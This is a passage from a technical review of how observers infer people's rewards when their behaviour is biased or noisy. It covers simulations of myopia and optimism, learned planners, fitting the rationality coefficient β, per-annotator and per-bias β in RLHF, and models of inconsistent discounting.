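For their main experiment, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions. Three states had rewards, and each reward could take four values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew the simulated person's bias and its exact strength, watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, and calculated the exact posterior. Chan and colleagues measured log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the posterior gave to the true reward function. An observer who considers all 64 candidates equally likely has a log loss of ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

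Some simulated people with biases were easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. Given enough data, every bias except prospect bias led to a lower log loss than rational behaviour did for at least one strength of the bias. After 30 steps, log loss was lowest for optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by the "illusion of control" with n = 0.1 and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Setting n to 0.1 gives the reverse of an illusion of control, since the person mistakes a 90% chance for a 55% chance. The results were similar on a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes.

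The differences were statistically significant, but the test pooled about 800,000 simulated runs, enough to make even small differences significant. It also used the best strength of each bias. The experiment therefore shows that some amount of bias can help an observer, but it doesn't show that the amount found in real people does.

A driving simulation shows how a bias can make it easier to infer what someone wants. A driver wants to keep up her speed and merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling. An observer has to infer which of four weights she puts on speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing about it. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she leaves the road to overtake the car in front when she cares enough about speed, so the observer learns more about the weight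 from her driving.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true weights | Score from acting on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely weights, the log loss before any observation is ln 4 = 1.386. Watching the driver who plans seven steps ahead barely improves on this. A loss of 0.690 is about what remains after narrowing four candidates to two. The last two columns come from a different inference method, which returns a single estimate. A similarity of 1 means the weights are in the right proportions, and a score of 1 means the resulting drive is optimal. Chan and colleagues started this method from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck, so those columns show how well it can do with a very favourable start.

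Boltzmann noise helps because the frequency of a person's mistakes shows how strong her preferences are, as in the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. If A is worth 1, 2 or 3 to her and B is worth nothing, she picks A 73%, 88% or 95% of the time at β = 1. A rational person would pick A every time in all three cases, so the robot couldn't tell from these choices how much A is worth to her. It would need to know this if it later had to choose between A and something worth 1.5.

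Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. All these gains depend on a precise model of the bias, because they come from small differences in behaviour that an observer with the wrong model would misinterpret.

### When the observer assumes ordinary noise

In the second part of the study, the people were still biased, but the observer assumed they were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The observer's log loss could then be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Using the wrong model also raised the loss by much more than the loss differed between biases when the observer had the right model.

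Watching someone choose can be worse than not watching, as the example of the biscuit and the cake shows. The biscuit is worth 1 to a woman now, and the cake, three steps away, is worth either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. She always takes the option she values more, but her discount factor is 0.7, so even a cake worth 2 is worth only 0.69 to her now, and she takes the biscuit in both cases. An observer who knows her discount factor learns nothing from her choice and stays at 50%, a log loss of 0.69. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 and β = 10 expects her almost never to pass up a cake worth 2, so after seeing her take the biscuit, this observer gives a probability of only 0.00008 that the cake is worth 2. This observer's log loss is 9.4 if the cake is worth 2, and 4.7 averaged over the two cases.

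Chan and colleagues did not measure regret in the random environments. A robot might sometimes choose well despite a very high log loss, if the rewards it wrongly favours lead to the same actions as the true ones. The high loss is also partly due to keeping β fixed. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, so an observer who chose β well would on average do no worse than one who ignored the behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further and adjusts β for each response.

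Even a rough model of the bias can help a lot. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. In the biscuit example, an observer who thinks the woman's discount factor is 0.6 also expects her to take the biscuit in both cases, so the mistake does no harm. Even an observer who confused two types of short-sightedness, a low γ and a short horizon, did better than one who assumed ordinary noise.

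This is encouraging for an ensemble of human models, which might need only the right types of bias and a few rough strengths. But Chan and colleagues gave the observer one model at a time, and each simulated person had one bias that never varied. Nobody seems to have published a replication of their experiments, with simulated or real people.

### Learning the bias from examples

An observer who does not know which bias a person has might learn it from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An observer who assumes he is a hyperbolic discounter might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing, and a robot acting on that conclusion might delete his draft so that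 he can write it again.

Shah and colleagues avoided choosing a bias in advance by using a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. It takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training can change its calculations so that the policy matches a biased person's behaviour. The program then holds the network fixed and infers an unknown reward function by adjusting the rewards until the network reproduces what the person did.

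Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means that this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments, and each of their two algorithms adds something to this:

- Algorithm 1 learns how the person plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- Algorithm 2 has no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network on 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased person.

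The simulated people moved around 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. There were six types: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed, and naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. In one grid, the naive discounter set out for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated discounter took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid that temptation.

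For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to model behaviour as optimal or Boltzmann-rational. They also tried an exact planner, which does the Bellman updates without a network's approximation errors but is based on nearly optimal behaviour. Each score below is the fraction of the maximum possible true reward that a robot obtained by planning optimally with the inferred rewards.

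| Method | Naive agent | Naive agent with noise | Average of all 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assuming optimality | 86.4% | 52.8% | 67.0% |
| Network assuming Boltzmann rationality | 74.4% | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 91.1% | 98.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.5% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner | 96.1% | 47.7% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the bias was better than assuming the wrong one. But for all six agents without noise, the exact planner beat both algorithms, although its model was wrong for five of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network to plan is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The scores for noisy agents complicate that conclusion. The exact planner scored only 8.7% for two of them, and its overall average was lower than either algorithm's. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have scored highest, but they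 did not test one.

The test was also easy to score well on. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that a robot mostly had to work out which square had the highest reward. A biased person whose choices have no noise often ends up on that square despite the bias, so the robot can score well with a poor understanding of the bias and of the other rewards.

In the experiment, the method that predicted the agent's actions best also inferred the worst rewards. Without known rewards or the assumption of near-optimality, the network predicted 71% of the noise-free naive agent's actions after the walls had moved, compared with 59% for Algorithm 1 and 25% for the exact planner. But a robot using the network's inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the possible reward, compared with 96.1% using the exact planner's.

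Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. He had also become more sympathetic to the Boltzmann formula, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He still thought it would lead an observer to interpret systematic mistakes as things the person wanted.

### Skipping the human model

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does without the planner. It trains a network on pairs of behaviour and known rewards to infer a reward function directly from a person's behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network matched or beat Algorithm 1 for all 12 agents and came close to the maximum score. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it does better because it doesn't have to learn a planner and then run it in reverse.

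They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a goal. The demonstrations were gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking up the object. Using the inferred rewards, the robot closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% when it learned from the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

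Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the network's output approaches the average reward function of the posterior as the training data grow. A network trained on a mixture of simulated people would therefore approximate the average of the joint posterior over rewards and human models. The proportions of the mixture would act as the prior over models, so someone would still have to decide how common each bias is.

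The method needs known rewards for training, and the new person must behave like the people in the training data. Real people's rewards aren't known, but Filan describes a trick from economics that could supply some by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility. But a person who misjudges probabilities may not value them that way, so the trick assumes people don't have some of the biases a researcher might want to study.

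### Options the person never considered

The shopper who bought the expensive peanuts may have planned well but not noticed the cheaper packet. To find out how much such mistakes matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths across four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal. Each person picked the best path she had considered. The observer knew the value of the goal and had to infer how much she minded lava and how much she minded taking longer, but it could be wrong about which paths she had considered.

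Each row of the table gives the average regret over 24 random pairs of sets. Regret is relative to an observer who knows the right set, so a negative number means the mistake happened to help.

| Where the best path is | Observer's set compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Leaves out some of her paths | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Adds paths she did not consider | −0.04 |
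| In both sets | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only in the observer's set | Adds paths she did not consider | 0.228 |
| Only in the observer's set | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did not make the robot's plan worse. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of the average.

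In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst path in the observer's set. One simulated person considered only two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The observer assumed she had rejected several shorter paths with less lava, and inferred that she liked lava and long paths.

The first two rows cancel out exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the person would choose the same path from either set, because swapping her set with the observer's then turns a loss into an equal gain. The average regret is therefore zero if both kinds of mistake are equally likely, but nothing guarantees that they are for real people.

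Freedman and colleagues suggest that an observer should include too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst cases less likely. This advice can fail for the peanut shopper, who considered only one packet. If the observer adds the cheaper one, her purchase looks like the worst available choice. Adding options prevents this only if some of them are worse than what she chose.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the random sets are not realistic, so they also tested a plausible human error. In a fifth grid, the person assumed that a path had to end at the goal, although the best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The observer treated this path as one she had considered and rejected, and the regret was 0.67.

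Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model how such blind spots arise. Their simulated drivers notice an object if it matters enough to their plan, but habit can make them overlook it, as someone used to warm weather might overlook ice. From 125 journeys by each of 1,000 drivers, the observer estimated the tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is penalised so heavily that drivers usually notice one whatever their habits, so their behaviour gives little evidence of the habit. The observer knows the rewards and infers only the bias. The estimated bias could later be used in a human model to infer a driver's unknown goals, provided that she overlooks the same things in that setting.

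## Estimating how rational a person is

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who fixed the rationality coefficient β at 10 could do worse than one who ignored the person. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it helps to measure β first. In more recent work, β can vary between people, between answers, or between the things a person is paying attention to.

### Measuring β on a known reward

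Ghosal and colleagues start with a calibration phase, in which they tell the person what to aim for. The observer then knows everything in the Boltzmann formula except β, and picks the value that makes the person's choices most probable:

β̂ = the β that maximises Σ ln P(choice | known reward, β)

Suppose a woman knows that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and she picks A 15 times out of 20. Her odds of picking A are 3 to 1, so the estimate of her β, written β̂, is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If she picked A every time, β̂ would be infinite. A very short calibration can go badly wrong, because someone whose real β is 1 picks A five times out of five about 21% of the time.

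The simulated people moved around a 10 × 10 grid of coloured squares, and the reward function gave a number to each of four colours. The observer asked each person five questions about each of four known reward functions, then five more to find an unknown one among 1,000 candidates. Each answer was a demonstration, a comparison of two paths, or the point at which the person would stop the robot. When people were Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, the observer with a fitted β had much lower regret than one who assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one who knew the true β.

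### Why a guess that is too high does more harm

In these simulations, underestimating β did much less harm than overestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain this.

Proposition 1 is not true in general. It states that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward function is among those that fit her choice best, whatever β̂ the observer uses. Suppose she can take a path over a red square, worth 0.8 to her, or a path over a blue one, worth 0.6. She takes the red path. At β̂ = 1, her true rewards give that choice a probability of 0.55, but rewards of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue fit better, giving it 0.80. The true reward function does always make her choice at least as probable as any other option, so it never fits her choice worse than a model that chooses at random.

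Proposition 2 states that the observer becomes more confident as β̂ increases. At β̂ = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β̂ grows without limit, the probability of every reward function that makes the observed choice a mistake drops to zero. The proof compares only these two extremes, and confidence need not rise steadily between them. If the two reward functions in the red and blue example are the only candidates, their probabilities start equal, move apart as β̂ increases, and then approach each other again. They end up equal because both reward functions make the red path the better choice.

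Proposition 3 is about mistakes. If the person passes up an option that is worth g more to her than the one she takes, then:

P(her choice | true reward function, β̂) ≤ exp(−β̂ × g)

With g = 1, the limit is 0.37 at β̂ = 1 and 0.000045 at β̂ = 10. An observer who greatly overestimates her rationality can therefore almost rule out the truth after she makes one mistake.

How much a wrong β̂ increases regret depends on what the observer can do when unsure. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, too low a β̂ leads to a regret of only 0.1, because C is nearly as good as the best option, while too high a β̂ can lead to a regret of 1. If C were worth only 0.6, an overly cautious observer would have a regret of 0.4. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available, which is sensible if the robot has a reasonably good safe option.

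### Which question to ask

A robot that can choose its questions also needs β to predict which answer will be most useful. Ghosal and colleagues score each possible question by its *expected information gain*:

gain = Σ over answers of P(answer) × KL(posterior after that answer, prior)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fully reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes–no question is worth one bit.

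Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, in which the person picks one path out of all possible paths, were the most informative only when the person was fairly rational. When β was low, comparisons were more informative, even though the person was equally rational in both. A noisy person who can choose any path will often choose one that reveals nothing about what she wants, while a comparison can leave those paths out.

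A made-up example shows the size of the effect. There are 100 paths and four equally likely reward functions. Each reward function gives 1 to a different path and 0 to the other 99, so 96 paths are worth nothing under any of them. The robot can ask the person for a demonstration or ask them to compare two of the four rewarded paths.

| β | Chance that a demonstration shows her favourite path | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from a comparison |
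|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 60% | 1.12 bits | 0.47 bits |

Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations narrowed the possibilities more than five comparisons did, but they assumed that the person makes no mistakes, so the result may not hold for someone who does.

People may also be better at one kind of feedback than another. Suppose the woman's β is 5 for comparisons but only 1 for demonstrations, because the controls are awkward. A robot that assumes 5 for both will ask for a demonstration, expecting 1.12 bits of information. It will get about 0.01 bits, even if it then interprets the demonstration with the right β.

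To separate these two uses of β, Ghosal and colleagues gave the robot either the right values or a default of 1 for choosing questions, and did the same for interpreting the answers. In one test, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. Using the right values to choose questions was especially important there, and the default did harm by underestimating how reliable comparisons were. In another test, demonstrations were the most reliable type of feedback, the default overestimated β for every type, and the values used to interpret answers had a significant effect. Guessing β low is therefore safer for interpreting answers than for choosing questions.

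### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions on the coloured grid. To infer one reward function, the observer estimated β from the person's feedback on the other four. The researchers used slippery controls to make demonstrations hard, while comparisons were easy.

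For demonstrations, the fitted β gave better results than β = 1. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the robot could choose between the two types of feedback, as one would expect if the robot learned to avoid asking for demonstrations.

The study had few participants, and its design favoured the method because the researchers built in a large difference in difficulty that a fixed β could not capture. They also assigned the reward functions, so they knew what each person was supposed to want. Outside a laboratory, someone would have to give people goals and trust them to pursue those goals as they pursue their own. Ghosal and colleagues call this a simplification, and note that the observer could instead fit β to choices made under an unknown reward function by averaging over the candidate reward functions,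 as the joint posterior does. They also left out the time and effort that each type of feedback takes.

### When the errors are systematic

One objection is that a noise parameter can represent only noise. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* points out that people often have systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and risk aversion. Ghosal and colleagues tested this objection with three biases from Chan and colleagues' catalogue, adding Boltzmann noise with β = 1 to each.

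| Bias in demonstrations | Effect of fitting β, compared with assuming β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Myopia (a low γ) | Lower regret |
| Extremal bias (the peak matters more than the total) | Lower regret |
| Optimism or pessimism | No improvement, and regret rises with the strength of the bias |

Even where fitting β helped, there was often a large gap between the fitted observer and one who knew the bias.

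Ghosal and colleagues looked for the reason by fitting β separately under many reward functions. For myopia, β̂ hardly changed between reward functions, so a value measured on a known reward could be reused on an unknown one, but for optimism it varied more. With very strong optimism or pessimism, Boltzmann rationality could not reproduce the behaviour well under any reward function they tried. Under extreme myopia (γ = 0.1), β̂ was stable and the fit was close, but an observer using the fitted β still did worse than one who knew the bias, because all the candidate reward functions fitted the behaviour about equally well.

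The biscuit and cake example shows what fitting β can and cannot correct. A woman chooses between a biscuit now, worth 1 to her, and a cake three steps later, worth 5 in the calibration phase. Her β is 1 and her discount factor is 0.7, but the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99. She values the cake at 1.72 now and chooses it 67% of the time. The observer thinks the cake is worth 4.85 to her now, so it attributes her frequent choice of the biscuit to noise and estimates β̂ = 0.19.

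Next, she chooses the biscuit over a cake that is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 2. An observer with the right model would give a probability of 0.45 that the cake is worth 2. The wrong model gives 0.47 with the fitted β̂ = 0.19 and 0.31 with β = 1, so fitting β removes nearly all of the error after a single choice.

Fitting β delays the wrong conclusion but does not prevent it. If the cake is worth 2, she takes the biscuit 58% of the time. The fitted model predicts that she takes it 46% of the time if the cake is worth 2 and 52% if it is worth 0.5, so her choices look more like those of someone who does not care much for the cake. On average, the odds in favour of this wrong conclusion reach 10 to 1 after about 97 choices, compared with 12 at β = 1. A low β makes each choice weaker evidence but does not change which value the choices favour.

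A coefficient β that varies between choices can work better than a fixed one if the observer can recognise the situations in which the person makes errors. Suppose the woman is impatient only when she is hungry. An observer who can tell when she is hungry can set β close to 0 for those choices and learn from the rest. If she is always impatient, she makes no patient choices to learn from, so the observer needs a model of her impatience.

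### A coefficient for each annotator

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The usual formula gives every annotator the same β. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) instead describes a formula in which each annotator has a coefficient between 0 (random labels) and 1 (full commitment to the task).

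Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate the coefficient from what they know about the annotator:

P(prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x) × (R(answer 1) − R(answer 2))))

b(x) = x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x lists the annotator's characteristics, such as age group and education, and b(x) replaces β. The first characteristic has a fixed weight of 1, because choices alone cannot determine the scale or sign of b(x).

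The program alternates between improving its estimates of R with the weights w fixed and improving w with R fixed. Each half of the problem is easy to solve, but the two together can have several local solutions, so the convergence proof requires starting values close enough to the true ones. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the method's 95% confidence intervals for the parameters contained the true values about 95% of the time.

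A coefficient can also be negative, which means that the annotator tends to prefer the worse answer. About half the annotators in the simulations had negative coefficients. Allowing negative coefficients resolves the objection about systematic error in one special case, when someone reliably prefers the worse answer.

Liu and colleagues then used PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from language models. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons. Compared with a baseline group, the estimated coefficient was 0.25 higher for people aged 45 to 54 and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluent English added only 0.01. The confidence intervals were narrow, but they may understate the uncertainty because the method treats all the comparisons as independent,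 even though many come from the same person and the same question.

A low coefficient may reflect different tastes rather than poor judgement, because the model assumes that everybody shares one reward function. If most annotators like long answers, for example, a minority who prefer short ones can look unreliable. Without this assumption, though, there would be no way to estimate b(x). Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, ran into the same problem with a β that depends on the person's situation. The probability of a path then depends on the sum of β(s) × R(s) over its states, and data from only one person can't separate the rationality β(s) from the reward R(s). Lerner also proposed observing several people with a shared goal, but did not manage to run the main experiments.

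Liu and colleagues also used their reward model to choose among up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. The answer whose reward had the highest lower confidence limit usually scored better on a separate reward model than the answer with the highest estimated reward. With 128 answers to choose from, the average scores were 249.7 and 244.3. Both methods used the same learned rewards, so the result supports caution about uncertain rewards but does not test whether a varying coefficient improved the rewards.

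### A coefficient for each suspected bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β separately for each comparison, according to how likely it is that a bias influenced the annotator. One of its examples is about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects such a bias, and the coefficient is:

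β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (h − D)))

β is one half when D equals the threshold h, and k sets how steeply β falls as D rises. With h = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9. Because D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, a correct answer to the Linda question keeps nearly full weight.

The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased one. Instead of using human annotators, they simulated labels that usually favoured the biased answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model answered correctly on 2,900 test questions. Before fine-tuning, it answered 42.4% correctly.

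| Biased labels for each correct label | β = 1 throughout | Varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 failed as badly as 1, and so did random values. A short calculation explains why. Let d be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, and suppose the reward model can set d freely for each question. At d = 0, the slope of the log-likelihood is proportional to:

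β for correct labels − 3 × (β for biased labels)

The correct answer gets the higher reward only if this is positive, so correct labels need more than three times the coefficient of biased ones. No fixed β can achieve that, because changing β only rescales the rewards and the majority's answer still gets the higher one.

Varying β can therefore correct a systematic error made by most annotators, but only if there is evidence besides their choices of which labels to distrust. Here the judge provided that evidence. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the correct-answer rate rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts on the types where they were consistently inverted.

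All the test questions had an answer that counted as correct, but many preferences have no correct answer. If someone chooses a small reward now over a larger one later, a judge may call it a bias even though it is what the person wants. The researchers acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they override choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people are less rational. However, such research shows how people tend to err, and a particular person may have had a good reason for their choice.

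### A coefficient for each feature

People can also be careful about one part of a task and careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot could conclude that the laptop does not matter. To allow for such lapses, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own coefficient:

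P(path) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i × θ_i × f_i(path))

For each feature i, f_i(path) is its total along the path, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how consistently she attends to it. Only the product β_i × θ_i affects her behaviour. If this product is close to zero, we cannot tell from the demonstrations whether she doesn't care about the feature or wasn't thinking about it.

The robot therefore has to ask the person for more information. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant. Among the rest, the robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, comparing the variation with that of simulated teachers who either optimised each feature or ignored it. It then says, for example, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the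 named feature a high β and the others a low one, and it does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

In simulations with a robot arm and ten initial demonstrations, choosing questions this way generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real arm by hand. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. People gave three demonstrations under each condition for each of two neglected features, and the researchers added these to a fixed initial set.

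| What the robot did before asking | How it weighted the demonstrations | Average change in normalised true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | Equally | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | Equally | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | Equally | −0.017 |
| Named the feature | With a separate β for each feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did not improve the learned reward unless the robot also changed the coefficients. When the researchers applied the same weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation still matters because it gives a reason to assume that the person was attending to the laptop. People's reports supported this assumption, since after an explanation they overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem.

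The study did not test how well the robot would detect neglect in real people's demonstrations, because the robot always named the right feature. The researchers had also told participants to care about all four features, which ruled out true indifference to the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters to the person, and request demonstrations only if it does.

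## Evidence from real people who discount inconsistently

An experimenter can give people a goal and measure how reliably they pursue it, but cannot assign them a degree of impatience. Research on inconsistent discounting has therefore used less direct evidence. Psychologists have asked volunteers to explain another person's choices, and economists have inferred rewards and discounting together from people's everyday decisions.

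### A walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues use examples in which someone walks across a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she eats at the doughnut shop instead. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and reaches the café.

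A consistent planner would not take Alice's path. If she wanted a doughnut, the other branch was closer to her starting point, and if she preferred the café, she should have kept walking. Naive hyperbolic discounting can explain what she did. Suppose that k = 1 and that a doughnut is worth 4 to her and the café 10. Suppose also that the two branches are two and three steps from her start, and the café is five steps away. At the start, the café counts as 10/6 = 1.67 and the nearer doughnut as 4/3 = 1.33, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut counts as 4 and the café, now two steps away, as 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in.

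With these distances, Alice takes this path only if the café is worth between 8 and 12. Below 8 she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 12 she would resist the second one. Evans and colleagues calculate a posterior of the same form, in which the café is better than the doughnuts but not by too much. Beth's path fits a sophisticated discounter. If her detour adds one step, she takes it when the café is worth between 9.3 and 12. Above 12, she can trust herself to resist the doughnuts on the short route.

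The model also allows for explanations other than temptation. Alice may discount consistently but choose almost at random. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have set out for it thinking it was open, then settled for the café.

### Do people explain the walks in the same way?

Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of volunteers in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw two earlier outings that suggested the walker liked the café, followed by either Alice's or Beth's walk. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. On average, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth, above explanations such as a wish for variety. Because the earlier outings had suggested what the walker liked, this experiment mainly tested how people explain a departure from a known preference.

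The second experiment left out the earlier outings and asked people to write their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Some suggested that Alice had not known about the nearer branch. The model also gave temptation a lower score, because only a narrow range of values makes a naive discounter walk as Alice did. Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations. However, the fourth category was "other", so the agreement shows little more than that most people gave kinds of explanation that the model included.

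In the third experiment, 50 volunteers saw the three outings described earlier, with two meals at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the volunteers thought the person did. Evans and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, which includes an even split. If each volunteer gave one yes-or-no answer, 7 points is the standard error, and the 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 40% to 68%.

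The model's probability and the volunteers' split also measure different things. If all 50 volunteers had agreed with the model that the café was the favourite with a probability of 0.59, and each had named the likelier option, all of them would have named the café. The split of 54% to 46% may instead mean that they held different views. A model without time inconsistency would treat the most frequent choice as the favourite, and the split does show that many volunteers did not.

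Even perfect agreement between the model and the volunteers would not show that the inferred preferences were correct. Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no real wants to check either against. People may share a mistaken theory of temptation, and a model built on the same theory would match their judgements. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as the standard for testing such methods.

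### Two systems instead of one discount curve

A person can reverse her preferences without discounting hyperbolically. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* attributes such reversals to two processes with separate reward functions, both of which discount exponentially. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. System 2 can override system 1, but this takes effort, and the cost is proportional to how much reward system 1 loses:

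value of an action = system 2's reward − ψ × (system 1's best possible reward − system 1's reward from this action)

The number ψ sets the size of the penalty for self-control. Suppose a dieter can have a doughnut or a kale smoothie. System 1's rewards are 1 for the doughnut and 0 for the kale, and system 2's are −1 and 1. The doughnut's value is then −1 and the kale's is 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses the kale only if ψ is at most 2.

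If the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, each system multiplies its reward by its own discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the dieter chooses the kale as long as ψ is at most 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. For ψ between 2 and 3.3, the dieter eats a doughnut today but orders kale for tomorrow, as a hyperbolic discounter might.

Ordinary inference gets such a person's preferences wrong. In a grid simulation with ψ = 5, dieters who started far from the doughnut walked around it to reach the kale, but those who started close to it ate it. An observer that assumed a single reward function inferred that they liked doughnuts, even when it had the true discount factors and plenty of data. If it had to choose between offering the dieter a doughnut and offering nothing, this observer would offer the doughnut, which is worth −1 by system 2's standard.

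Observers who used the correct dual-system model found that only system 1's reward for the doughnut was positive. But the paper has two versions of that model, which differ in whether the cost of self-control takes account of system 2's later decisions. Observers who assumed the wrong version inferred the wrong preferences in one case and the right order of preferences in the other, even though their general theory was right in both. All the dieters were simulated, so the results do not show that people have two such systems.

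The two theories make different predictions that researchers could test. With ψ = 1, the dieter would eat the kale today, but resisting the doughnut lowers the value of eating the kale from 1 to 0. She would therefore pay to have the doughnut removed even though she would not eat it. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter who knows that she will choose the kale gains nothing from removing the doughnut.

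The dual-system model also offers a way to decide which preference a helper should serve, if we assume that system 2's rewards represent what the person really wants. The paper acknowledges this assumption, and a dieter's choices cannot confirm it. Someone who enjoys doughnuts and feels guilty about them may consider the enjoyment as much her own as the guilt.

### Rewards and discounting in economic data

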